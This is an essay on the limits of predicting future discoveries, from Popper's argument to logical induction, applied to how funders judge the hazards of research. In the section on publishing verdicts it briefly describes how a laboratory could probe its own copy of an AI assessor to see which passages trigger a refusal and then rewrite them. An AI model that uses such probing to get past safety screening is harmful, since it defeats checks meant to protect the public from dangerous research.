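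Philosophers worked out the paradox in the 1960s as part of a debate about free will. Michael Scriven (1965) imagined someone who is determined to be unpredictable and who has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor. He can work out the prediction for himself and then do something else. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had wrongly assumed both would have enough time. Each has to finish a calculation that covers the other's, so they cannot both finish. This is a good objection to Scriven's version, but it doesn't affect the light bulbs, where the predictor must commit itself at 11:59 and the circuit only has to read a button.

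Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers put the paradox into roughly this form in 2010. As Takács reports, they held that it needs three conditions: the predictor is part of the universe, the predicted system learns of the prediction, and that system is built to do the opposite. An observer outside the universe doesn't meet the first condition and doesn't have to press a button. If SIP9000 presses blue by default whenever it cannot find a consistent answer, such an observer can foresee both that it will press blue and that the red bulb will light. SIP9000 can work this out too if it knows its own default, but it cannot register "red" at 11:59 without changing what happens at noon. In this example, the predictor is limited in what it can truthfully announce, which is a narrower limit than one on what it can know.

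The two limits coincide if the predicted system responds to the knowledge itself. In the 1960s Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, supposed that it works like a clock and asked what would happen if a man learned a prediction of his own behaviour. In Takács's adaptation, a man named Peter has a computer that deduces what he will decide from the laws of nature and the state of his brain, then shows him the result. Reading it changes the brain state the computer worked from, so the prediction may be out of date as soon as he sees it. If the computer allows for the change and displays a new prediction, he can read that too, which changes his brain again.

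Takács concludes that nobody can predict their own decisions with certainty, but the example shows only that a prediction *may* fail in this way. A change in Peter's brain need not change his decision. If the screen shows that he will eat breakfast tomorrow, seeing it will change his brain slightly, but he will probably still eat breakfast. The prediction would be certain to fail only if Peter, like the circuit, always did the opposite of what was predicted.

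Rummens and Cuypers disagree with their critics about why the paradox arises. Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that being outside the universe does not help an observer who predicts by following an algorithm. If something inside the universe can run the same algorithm, it can compute the observer's prediction and do the opposite. According to Takács, Rummens answered in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents such as people. Gijsbers seems to be right about any predictor whose method others can copy. Syrakos argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) that the whole debate rests on a confusion between mental and physical notions, and that the paradox shows only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. That fairly describes the light bulbs, and it suggests that in practice an assessor should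 worry when somebody has both a reason and the power to prove the assessment wrong.

### The diagonal construction

The contrary circuit is a small example of a method Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose four predictors have each forecast a sequence of four binary digits.

| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
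| Predictor 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor 3 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Predictor 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 0, 1. Changing each one gives 1, 0, 1, 0. This sequence differs from the first predictor's forecast in the first digit, from the second's in the second digit, and so on, so every predictor on the list gets at least one digit wrong. Adding a fifth predictor who forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 doesn't help, because each forecast would then need a fifth digit, and the same construction would make the new predictor's fifth digit wrong.

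The construction also works against a single predictor that learns. Suppose it guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It starts by guessing 0, and an opponent who knows the rule writes 1. It then guesses 1, and the opponent writes 0. The digits are now tied, so it guesses 0 again, and the opponent writes 1. The predictor will be wrong every time, yet the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could continue. A second predictor that always guessed the opposite of the last digit would get everything right on this sequence after the first digit, but an opponent could construct another sequence to defeat that rule too.

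In this example, a sequence is unpredictable relative to a method of prediction. For every method there is a sequence that defeats it, but it doesn't follow that a single sequence defeats every method.

### What undecidability rules out

Turing used the same construction to show that some questions about computers have no general method of solution. Svozil gives the proof in terms of prediction. Suppose there were a program, PREDICT, that could take any other program and its input and determine whether that program would eventually stop or run forever. A programmer could use it to write a new program, A, that does the following:

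1. A receives the code of some program B.
2. It asks PREDICT whether B will stop when B receives its own code as input.
3. If PREDICT's answer is that B will stop, A runs forever. If the answer is that B will run forever, A stops.

When A is given its own code, it runs forever if PREDICT answers that it will stop, and stops if PREDICT answers that it will run forever. PREDICT is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) finds the same pattern in Gödel's theorem and in the theory of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed local rules. The proofs define a rule that applies each expression or program to itself and reverses the result, then apply that rule to itself.

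A computer is a physical object, so the result also applies to physics. Svozil concludes that no consistent theory can predict the behaviour of every mechanical system. *Physical unknowables* restricts the claim to deterministic systems capable of universal computation, meaning that they can run any program. It also calls the events that cannot be predicted "provable indeterministic", which goes too far, because a program that nobody can predict still follows its rules at every step.

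Real computers have limited memory, so each must eventually stop or return to an earlier state. A larger computer could simulate it to find out which. Svozil accepts this and asks whether the answer would come soon enough to be useful. As program length increases, the longest time a program can run before stopping grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A related measure is the maximum number of 1s that a Turing machine with a given number of internal states can print on a blank tape before it stops. This maximum is 1 for one state, 4 for two, 6 for three and 13 for four.

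Mathematicians did not know the record for five states until 2024, when an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge established whether each five-state machine stops and found the record to be 4,098. Turing's theorem did not prevent this, because it rules out a single method that works for all machines, not finding the answer for a particular machine or even for millions of them. Takács overlooks this distinction in saying that Gijsbers proved no deterministic system can ever be predicted. Astronomers' accurate predictions of eclipses are a counterexample. A funder who asks whether a research programme could produce a dangerous organism is asking about one case, and no theorem shows that question to be unanswerable. It may still be too hard for anybody to answer, but showing that would require a different argument.

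Undecidability also limits discovery. Svozil cites a theorem by E. Mark Gold that for any mechanical learner, there is some computable rule the learner will fail to identify from the rule's behaviour, even if it observes the system from outside without disturbing it. So no mechanical procedure will find every law of nature from observations. As with Turing's theorem, we can't tell from Gold's theorem which laws a given learner will miss.

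### Limits that more computing power does not remove

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, argues that even an exotic computer could not avoid these limits. He reduces a predictor to two functions of the history of the universe, one for the question it considers and one for its yes-or-no answer. The same description fits a device that observes, remembers or controls something. His impossibility results follow from this definition alone, without assumptions about the laws of physics. They hold even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum mechanics, and even for devices that can compute what no Turing machine can or send signals faster than light.

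The simplest argument against self-prediction resembles the liar paradox. A machine asked "Will your answer to this question be no?" is wrong whether it answers yes or no. Wolpert's earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II*, turns this into a theorem that no physical computer is predictable to itself, because a computer's prediction cannot be its own logical inverse. The companion paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, applies similar reasoning to pairs of predictors and concludes that no universe can contain two scientists who are both infallible in their calculations about it. The impossibility remains even if the machine's input includes the correct answer, because giving that answer makes it wrong.

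These results suit Popper's purposes better than his own proof, because they do not depend on how long a calculation takes. But each guarantees only that a device will get at least one question wrong, and the question in the proof refers to the device's own answer. Whether a slow neutron can split a uranium nucleus is not such a question, so a machine could be right about every reaction in nuclear physics without contradicting any of Wolpert's theorems.

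### An AI system ahead of human science

Popper's proof applies only to a predictor's own results. An AI system that does science is a different predictor from the community of human scientists, so the proof does not rule out that it could know today what they will find out in ten years, or even list their next hundred discoveries in full detail. But the system would then have made those discoveries itself, like Le Verrier when he wrote his letter, except that it might have thousands to report.

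Mathematics is the simplest case to imagine, because a proof needs no laboratory. Suppose a company's unreleased model has written several hundred manuscripts, each claiming a new theorem. Some include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The rest have only ordinary written proofs, which could contain errors.

If most of the manuscripts are correct, someone inside the company could predict theorems that mathematicians elsewhere would not prove for another ten years. They would only have to read the manuscripts, though it would look like foresight to anyone who did not know about them. The model found the theorems by producing proofs, as mathematicians do. Any manuscript that turns out to be wrong will resemble Le Verrier's case for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

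The model can foresee its own later work no better than a mathematician can. In August, it might name some topics and guess which problems look promising, but to state the theorems it will prove in September with adequate grounds, it would have to prove them in August. The company could get the results sooner by running a copy of the model on faster hardware, but the copy would then have discovered them. A more capable system could perhaps foresee everything a weaker one will find, but it would have future results of its own that it could not foresee. Popper's argument about societies of predictors covers all these systems together. Once people consult an AI system, its results are among their society's results, and the society still cannot list all of those in advance.

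Where a discovery happens matters for judging its hazard. If an AI system works out in detail how an unexplored line of biology could produce a deadly organism, the hazard exists from then on, wherever the output is stored, even if no biologist has run an experiment. Officials who asked for a warning will have it, along with a file to protect. This is still better than learning of the danger from a journal, because one organisation may be able to guard a file but cannot guard what every laboratory in the field already knows. That advantage depends on speed and secrecy, and it lasts only until someone else repeats the work.

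The officials might instruct the system to delete its reasoning and report only "yes" or "no". This would reduce what a thief could steal, and it is consistent with Popper's argument, since a single word contains no recipe. But if the system reached its answer by working out the recipe, anyone with a copy of the system may be able to make it do so again. If it used an easier method, such as recognizing that a similar organism already exists in nature, it has not predicted a discovery, and its answer is only as reliable as the comparison. The officials also cannot check the answer once the reasoning is deleted.

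### When the verdict is published

A prediction can alter the events it is about. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the legend in which a father tries to escape a prophecy and so helps to fulfil it. *Popper e o “efeito Édipo”*, an article in Portuguese, connects the effect with self-fulfilling and self-refuting prophecies. It also counts Popper among those who see no fundamental difference between the natural and the human sciences. The light bulb example supports this view, because a circuit with no mind can make a prediction fail as effectively as a person can.

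If the annoyance that Lanouette describes set Szilard thinking, Rutherford's 1933 speech dismissing atomic power helped bring about its own refutation. Szilard might have thought of a chain reaction anyway, and Chadwick's discovery of the neutron mattered more to the idea than Rutherford's scorn did. Similarly, judging some research dangerous could lead anyone looking for a weapon to pursue it, and judging it safe could attract people who then find the danger.

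Publishing a verdict can affect whether it proves true if it concerns events that people can produce or prevent. If a government believes the prediction "This programme will lead to a bomb within ten years" and closes the programme, the prediction fails, which may have been the purpose of making it. Publication cannot falsify a claim about nature, such as "This reaction can release enough energy for a bomb". The encyclopedia entry *self prediction* makes the same distinction when it limits the regress argument to events that people can produce or prevent, and exempts scientific laws and the behaviour of stars.

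Even when people respond to a forecast, a published figure can still be correct. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts that change how people vote. The reasoning also works for hazards. Suppose a programme has a 12 percent chance of causing a serious accident if nobody publishes a forecast, and that laboratories respond to a forecast by taking precautions, so that each percentage point in the published figure lowers the real chance by half a point. If an assessor publishes p percent, the real chance becomes

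12 − p/2.

An assessor who publishes 12 percent will be wrong, because publication will lower the chance to 6 percent. One who publishes 8 percent will be right, because publication will lower the chance by 4 points, from 12 percent to 8. A correct figure exists here because the chance changes gradually with the published figure. If a funder approves everything below some threshold and refuses everything above it, the chance can jump at the threshold, and there may be no figure that remains correct after publication. The assessor also has to know how people will respond, which may be unknown for a new technology.

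A defender of Popper can argue that keeping the verdict secret does not avoid the difficulty, because the assessor must then predict that the secret will hold, which depends on what the assessor and everybody else will learn later. Secrecy also fails against anyone who has the same AI system. A laboratory could run its proposal through its own copy, see which passages trigger a refusal, and rewrite them before submitting it. Like Scriven's contrary man, the laboratory could work out the prediction without being told.

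Acting on an assessor's verdict also affects what anyone can learn about the assessor's accuracy. If the assessor calls a programme safe and it then produces something terrible, everybody will know about the mistake, but if a funder refuses a harmless programme because the assessor called it dangerous, the mistake will stay hidden unless somebody elsewhere does the work.

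## Whether probabilities get round the argument

Popper's proof and the theorems that followed it apply to a predictor that has to give a definite answer. Forecasters often give a probability instead. They can say that a result has a 30 percent chance of coming true without knowing the result, so they can apparently accept everything Popper claimed about future knowledge and still make forecasts. This is the most common reply to Popper, and it might satisfy a funder, who doesn't need the recipe for a weapon if an assessor can say whether the chance of the research producing one is 1 in 20 or 1 in a million.

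### Longtermism and the coin flip

People argued about this reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers, in 2020 after Vaden Masrani, a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, posted *A case against strong longtermism*. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had defended a strong form of it using expected values, which multiply what is at stake by its probability. In one of their examples, the future contains a quadrillion lives, and giving $10,000 to help prevent a repressive world government saves 100 of them on average. In effect, this assumes that the gift raises the chance of keeping those lives by one in ten trillion. Masrani objected to comparing such an invented number with the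 measured effects of malaria nets, which save a life for about $3,500. Greaves and MacAskill later dropped the example, but Masrani also used Popper's argument, which would apply to any replacement.

The commenter Flodorner answered that people predict future knowledge all the time using probabilities. Before tossing a coin, he can say that there is a 50 percent chance he will know in a minute that it landed heads. Masrani replied that this predicts only that he will have some knowledge, not what it will be. Similarly, a physicist can say that somebody will one day unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, but can't write down the theory. Max Daniel thought that Flodorner had predicted more than this. We expect to know the result in a minute whatever the odds are, so saying that the odds are even adds information.

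Daniel's point is easier to see with a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Information theory measures how much a forecaster still has to learn about a toss. For a fair coin it is one bit, the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For the bent coin it is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

Someone who knows the coin is bent therefore already has about half of the information the toss will provide. Only a forecaster with nothing left to learn from the toss knows the whole result in advance, and Popper's line about anticipating tomorrow's knowledge is plainly true only of that forecaster. Flodorner made the same objection to the formal proof, which Popper conceded rules out only complete predictions.

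Masrani still has a good answer for the unified theory. We can name both outcomes of a coin toss in advance, but we cannot list the theories that might unify physics, so we cannot divide the odds among them. We can give a probability that such a theory will arrive by 2100, but as Masrani said, that is a prediction about whether the knowledge will come.

### Where the numbers come from

Even a forecaster who can list every outcome needs some reason to choose one set of probabilities over another. Masrani first put this in terms of infinity. For every whole number there is a possible future in which somebody shouts it, so there are infinitely many possible futures, and he argued that this makes the expected value of the future undefined. But a forecaster can assign probabilities to infinitely many futures by giving the future with "1" a probability of 1/2, the future with "2" a probability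 of 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, which add up to exactly 1. Daniel distinguished the complaint that no assignment exists, which is false, from the complaint that many exist and any choice among them is arbitrary. Masrani confirmed that he meant the second.

Daniel thought even this complaint proved too much, since it would stop him from estimating how many guests would come to his Christmas party. Another commenter, Elliott Thornley, argued that anyone should rather bet on a six-sided die landing on 1 than on a twenty-sided die doing so, even though infinitely many things might happen while either die is in the air. Masrani, in *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, answered that a probability is a tool, which people should judge by how well it serves their purpose. We give each face of a six-sided die a probability of 1/6 because doing so works, and we might choose other numbers if the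 die fell in sand. He argued that anyone who proposes a number has to defend it with either data or a physical theory that justifies using probabilities. He thought longtermists had neglected data, and that Popper had shown that a theory of society's long-term future is impossible.

This is a serious challenge to a hazard assessor, because "five percent" looks the same on a form whether it summarizes two hundred similar programmes or only the assessor's feeling. A probability derived from a theory can also mislead, as when Gamow's theory gave a minute probability for the splitting of uranium. But defenders of probability also make the strong point that somebody has to decide. Thornley argued that people who won't assign probabilities leave themselves open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. A third commenter replied that this applies only to people who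 are willing to take either side of a bet at a stated price, since anyone else can decline to bet.

A funder can't decline in that way, because approving and refusing a programme are both decisions. Suppose the programme will bring a benefit worth 1 unit if it goes well and a loss of 999 units if it ends in catastrophe, and let p be the chance of catastrophe. Approving it pays on average only if

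(1 − p) × 1 > p × 999,

which means that p must be below 1 in 1,000. Someone who cares about average results and approves the programme is acting as if the chance were below that line, whether or not anybody has written a number down. The funder doesn't need an exact figure, but does need some reason for thinking that the chance is on one side of the line, and this brings back the demand for data or theory.

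### Different in degree or in kind

Daniel objected that climate forecasts and forecasts about dangerous AI "differ in degree but not in kind". Masrani later replied, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, by distinguishing laws from trends. When a commenter objected that nobody had yet built human-level AI, Daniel had also answered that nobody had seen six degrees of global warming either. He thought that planners who rely only on what looks predictable have a poor record, and he mentioned *The Population Bomb*, a 1968 book that forecast mass famine.

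In his reply, Masrani trusts the modest findings of climate forecasting, such as that more greenhouse gas will warm the planet, but doubts many of the detailed ones. He cites a 2008 survey in which only 19 percent of climate scientists thought that computer models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years ahead. This makes his position consistent, but it also means that some climate forecasts are well supported and others hardly at all.

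Daniel seems to be right about any event that people can already describe. "A power station will sell electricity from fusion by 2050" is harder to judge than "the planet will be warmer in 2050", but better evidence would help with both. The commenter who raised human-level AI was thinking of a different case, people in 1900 trying to reason about the internet. More evidence about telegraphs would not have helped them much, because they had no question about the internet for it to help answer.

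Readers of Deutsch have since used Popper's argument against *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass human beings. They object that it extends present trends through discoveries that nobody has made, which they consider impossible in principle. In their view, admitting that the dates may be wrong doesn't answer the objection, because the forecast still treats the outcome as inevitable. This is a good objection to anyone who claims to know the path AI development will take, or that no other path is possible. But many of the milestones in such a forecast, such as outperforming the best human programmers, are predictions by function, which Popper's argument doesn't rule out. Some of the critics also make predictions that depend on future discoveries, such as that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that language models will never become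 creative thinkers without a philosophical breakthrough. If the critics can have reasons for their predictions, so can the forecasters, and the two sets of reasons have to be compared on their merits.

### Today's probability and tomorrow's

A forecaster who uses probabilities has to follow the averaging rule that Taleb connected with MacIntyre's wheel. The probability she gives an event today must equal the average of the probabilities she might give it tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one.

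Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a modified virus spreads through the air. A test is due next week. If the virus does spread this way, the test will be positive 80 percent of the time. If it doesn't, the test will still be positive 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such viruses, 100 would spread through the air, and 80 of these would test positive, as would 90 of the other 900. A positive result would therefore raise the chance that the virus spreads through the air to 80 in 170, and a negative result would lower it to 20 in 830.

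| Test result | Chance of this result | Probability afterwards | Chance × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17% | 47% | 8% |
| Negative | 83% | 2.4% | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 10% |

The assessor's probability estimate is certain to change next week, by about 13 percentage points on average. She knows it is more likely to fall than to rise, but the rise would be much larger than the fall, and the two cancel out exactly when weighted by their probabilities.

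Popper was right that she can't hold next week's opinion today, but she can use the rule. Her 10 percent is already an average of the two opinions she might come to hold, weighted by how likely each is, and she can see from the table what the test is worth. If the funder refuses everything above 5 percent, it should refuse the programme today. But there is an 83 percent chance that the test would let it approve the programme next week, so a sensible funder would pay for the test before deciding.

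The rule applies only if the assessor can list the possible results beforehand and knows what she would conclude from each. Hahn and Strassmann tested for products close to uranium and found barium. An assessor listing the possible results a week earlier would not have included barium.

### Prices for theorems that nobody has proved

The assessor in this example was waiting for news from a laboratory, whereas Popper's formal argument was about a machine working out its own future results. Ordinary probability theory does not help in the machine's case. A machine that has the axioms of arithmetic needs only time to derive every theorem it will ever prove. But probability theory requires that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In formal logic every statement implies any mathematical truth, so "1 + 1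 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A reasoner who obeys the theory perfectly must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated it.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard, based on a stock market, that a machine with limited time can meet. They were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which studies the theory of AI.

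1. The machine works in a fixed formal language, such as that of arithmetic, while a slow process proves theorems one after another and reports them.
2. Each sentence of the language has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
3. Every day the machine sets prices for shares and revises old ones. A price of 50 cents means that it gives the sentence a probability of 50 percent.
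4. Traders, which are themselves computer programs, buy and sell at those prices.
5. The machine counts as a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

A trader is efficient if the time it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. Suppose the machine always charged 5 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a very simple trader could keep buying these shares and make an average of about 5 cents on each, for ever. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents. It needn't become more accurate than that unless there is a fast way to tell which digits are sevens.

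Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet this standard. The traders exist only inside the calculation. For any trader, the machine can find prices at which that trader would make no trades. It therefore combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and finds such prices for the combined trader. The resulting prices reflect many patterns long before the slow process can prove the individual cases. For example, if a program only ever produces numbers in a certain range, the machine eventually gives a high probability to outputs in that range, even for runs it hasn't had time to carry out.

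The market can even price sentences that resemble the circuit that always lights the other bulb. One example is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders would profit by buying such sentences if the machine priced them clearly below 50 cents, since they would then be true, and by selling them if it priced them clearly above, since they would then be false. The prices therefore settle very close to 50 cents, where no efficient trader can tell whether a price is above or below that.

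The standard rules out only unlimited winnings, so all these guarantees apply just to the long run. A trader may win a million dollars and then stop winning. The prices can be absurd for a million days and the machine can still qualify, because changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it meets the standard. A mathematician can't use any theorem of this kind to work out how far to trust the machine's price for a famous conjecture on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that convergence may be very slow, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

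Flodorner and Daniel both noticed a resemblance between Popper's ideas and this work, and Masrani agreed, so none of them treated it as a refutation. Popper could have accepted the work. It doesn't refute his proof, because a price of 95 cents doesn't prove the theorem and the machine can't get its later results early. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, lists strong trust in their own reasoning as a property of logical inductors. They come to expect their later prices to be better than their present ones but can't predict what the improvements will be, which is the averaging rule again.

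His second statement is more vulnerable. It denies that any rational method can predict the growth of scientific knowledge, but this algorithm is a rational method for predicting which mathematical statements will turn out to be provable. Although it works only in the long run and only in mathematics, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no method exists, provided that giving a probability counts as predicting. The method avoids the problem of new ideas by fixing the language at the start. Its list already includes every theorem that mathematicians can express in that language, even theorems that use concepts nobody has defined yet, which are written out at enormous length. But it does not single these out as worth attention. Garrabrant and colleagues say the algorithm does not "think about what to think about", and deciding that may be most of the work in research.

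### Andrew Wiles on the last morning

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was about to give up. He took a final look at his method to understand why it could not work, and suddenly saw how to repair the proof.

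Critics of long-range forecasting use this story to argue that probabilities for discoveries are worthless. Nobody knew more than Wiles about how close the proof was, yet he was close to despair less than a day before he had it. They think he could not have known, because until someone has the missing idea, nobody can tell whether it is an hour or a century away. On this view, any probability reflects only how the forecaster feels.

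Wiles was deciding whether to carry on, not estimating a probability. But suppose that every morning for a year he had put the chance of finding the repair that day at 1 in 365. On the last morning his figure would have looked foolish, but it would have been no more mistaken than giving a die a 1 in 6 chance of landing on four just before it does. A forecaster has good *calibration* if events to which she gives a chance of 1 in 365 happen about once in 365 times, and one morning can't show whether she has it. That morning is also an unfair example, because people tell the story only because Wiles succeeded, and there are few stories about mathematicians who despaired of a proof and were right.

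An opponent of the critics offered them a bet on whether a commercial fusion plant would be running by 2030, at odds of 100 to 1 on whichever side they chose. Someone with no idea about the growth of knowledge should be indifferent between the sides. One critic said he would take the bet and leaned towards yes, but that his feeling carried no information about the discoveries still missing. If that were so, he would have no reason to lean. He could say he was guessing, but then his guesses should do no better than coin flips over many such bets, which people can check.

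The story does count against using probabilities as an alarm. A reasonable estimate of Wiles's chance of success would have stayed low every morning, then jumped almost to certainty within minutes. A funder who waits for the probability of a dangerous discovery to rise before stepping in may get no more warning than Wiles did. Probabilities for discoveries are more useful for setting policy beforehand, such as how many risky programmes to allow at once.

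### A question that somebody can already ask

Fermat wrote his Last Theorem in the margin of a book in about 1637. For the next three and a half centuries, anybody who understood it could have bet on whether mathematicians would prove it by a given date, and revised the odds as they proved it for one exponent after another. But nobody in 1637 could have given any probability, even a low one, to a proof that used modular forms, because mathematicians first studied those functions in the nineteenth century.

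As with Fermat's claim, somebody can state the questions about the coin, the digits of π and the fusion plant today, and people can tell later what the answers were. Probabilities get round Popper's argument provided a question meets both conditions. The question "Can a neutron break uranium into large pieces?" met them in 1935. Noddack had already suggested the idea in print, so an assessor could have given it a probability that people could later judge against the answer.

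A funder can often meet the condition by asking about effects, such as whether a programme will lead within twenty years to something that kills a million people. But the probability has to cover every way this could happen, including ways nobody has thought of, and the assessor cannot use either the averaging rule or the market in theorems to work out how much to allow for those.

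## Sorting hazard judgments by the knowledge they need

Popper's argument applies to a hazard judgment if the verdict depends on what an undiscovered finding turns out to be, because the assessor would need knowledge that nobody has yet. If the verdict would follow whatever the finding was, the argument doesn't apply, because an assessor can make the judgment without knowing what anyone will discover.

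To apply this test, an assessor lists the grounds for the verdict, imagines several different findings, including unwelcome ones, and checks whether the grounds would still support the verdict in each case. Suppose that in 1935 two assessors considered an experiment in which neutrons strike a gram of uranium. One concluded that the gram could not release more energy than Einstein's formula E = mc² allows for its mass. The other concluded that it would not release enough energy to matter in a war. If uranium nuclei then turn out to split, only the first conclusion still follows. It offers little reassurance, however, because the formula allows a gram about 9 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy of the Nagasaki bomb.

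A judgment that passes the test can also be false. Gamow assumed nothing about future findings when he gave a tiny probability for the splitting of uranium, but the theory he relied on was wrong. Physicists could at least examine that theory at the time, which they couldn't have done with a discovery not yet made.

The test works the same way for people and machines because it depends on the grounds for a verdict, not on who reached it. Officials can't apply it to an AI system that reports only "safe" or "dangerous".

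### Six kinds of judgment

The table sorts hazard judgments into six kinds. D stands for a dangerous thing or event. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria.

| Judgment | Example | Logical form | Does it follow whatever anyone discovers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This harm is physically impossible | No bomb can release more energy than its mass times the speed of light squared | Nothing is D, if law L holds | Yes, as long as L holds |
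| This dangerous thing is physically possible | Mirror bacteria could live | Known laws permit at least one D | Yes, as long as those laws hold |
| If someone made this thing, that would follow | If an element emits two neutrons for each one it absorbs, it can sustain a chain reaction | If A, then B | Yes, if A includes every condition that B needs |
| This stated experiment will come out so | A bomber crossing this radio beam will reflect a signal that a receiver can detect | Experiment E gives result R | Only if existing theory implies R |
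| Discoveries here will come at this rate | Chemists will report about forty new compounds a year | About N findings a year, whatever they say | Yes, unless a finding changes the rate |
| Nothing dangerous will turn up here | Nothing learned from bombarding uranium will help anyone make a weapon | No finding leads to any D | No, unless an upper limit rules out every D |

Forecasts of a specified experiment's result are the hardest to classify, because the result is itself a finding. If existing theory implies the result, the assessor needs only the theory to predict what the experiment will show if the theory is right. Le Verrier predicted Neptune this way. If theory leaves the result open, an unqualified forecast would require knowledge that nobody has yet, although people who can list the possible results can still give each one a probability.

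A forecast of a rate leaves out the content of the discoveries, so it mostly passes. But it rests on a trend, and Popper accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a law is universal, while a trend is a particular historical fact that may reverse when the conditions behind it change. A discovery can change those conditions. For example, if one of next year's forty compounds speeds up the making of all the others, the forecast for the year after will be too low.

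### One example or every possible finding

The claims "some danger lies here" and "no danger lies here" need very different evidence. One example is enough to establish a danger, because once someone has shown that known laws permit a dangerous thing, later harmless findings don't make it impossible. An assessor can't establish that there is no danger by going through examples, since that claim covers every finding the research could produce, including those nobody can describe yet.

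Popper's account of science relies on the same asymmetry. He thought of laws of nature as prohibitions, so the law of conservation of energy can be restated as "There is no perpetual motion machine". No number of observations can prove a universal statement like this, but one working machine would refute it. Popper therefore advised scientists to test their theories severely and provisionally keep those that survive. This is good advice in physics, where a refutation means giving up a theory. A funder could treat "Nothing dangerous will turn up here" the same way, since it is also a universal statement, but its refutation might be a catastrophe.

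A long record of harmless findings is weaker evidence of a field's safety than it seems. A geologist can estimate how much oil remains undiscovered because she knows the size of the Earth. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, points out that nobody can make a similar estimate for knowledge, because we can't compare what we know with what we don't. Five hundred harmless results might be most of what there is to discover in a field or a tiny part of it. Rescher also warns against moving from "we have no good reason to think that science will change" to "we have good reason to think that it won't". People assessing hazards can easily make the same mistake if they treat the lack of a reason to expect danger as a reason to expect safety.

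An upper limit avoids the problem because it rules out a harm by its kind or size, so the assessor doesn't have to list the findings that might cause it. But it rules out only that harm. In the mid-1930s the Tizard Committee, which advised the British Air Ministry on defence against aircraft, heard reports that Germany had a radio "death ray". It asked the physicists Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins whether such a weapon could damage aircraft or disable their crews. According to *Tracking radar* (Bushell, 2019), the two physicists quickly calculated that it would need an impossibly large amount of energy.

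If they had also concluded that research on radio waves held no danger for airmen, they would have been wrong. The calculation gave Wilkins the idea of using radio waves to detect aircraft, which became radar. In the war that followed, radar helped fighter pilots intercept bombers and anti-aircraft gunners aim at night. Bushell quotes a November 1940 report on gun radar in which the physicist Patrick Blackett wrote of "a doubled efficiency of fire". Even the verdict on the death ray depended partly on the equipment of the time. Bombers in 1935 had almost no electronics, but armed forces have since tested microwave beams that disable small drones by overloading their electronics.

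The asymmetry doesn't make warnings more useful than reassurances. Showing that a danger is possible doesn't show that this programme, or anyone, will produce it. Chemistry, microbiology and nuclear physics all involve things that could kill many people, so a funder who refused any research that could be dangerous would have to stop funding all three. Supposed examples of danger can also be mistaken. Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is not enough to overturn a theory, because the observer may have made an error, and a single alarming calculation deserves the same caution.

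### Conditional judgments and hidden assumptions

In 1948 Popper gave a lecture in Amsterdam called *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*. He argued that science typically gives us conditional predictions, of the form "If X takes place, then Y will take place", and he called a flat "Y will take place" a prophecy. He accepted that science sometimes makes successful prophecies, such as forecasts of eclipses, and explained how it does so:

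1. If X takes place, then Y will take place. (This comes from scientific laws.)
2. X will take place. (This comes from knowledge of the particular system.)
3. Therefore Y will take place.

Over long periods, the second line is available only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", a phrase the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the lecture. The solar system qualifies because empty space separates it from other stars and its planets repeat their motions. Popper thought societies clearly do not qualify, since they change quickly and don't repeat themselves.

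An assessor who makes a conditional judgment needs only the first line. "If somebody released this virus, it would spread between people" can be well supported even if nobody knows whether anyone will release it. But such a judgment usually also relies on unstated conditions, and one of these may be an assumption about what people will discover.

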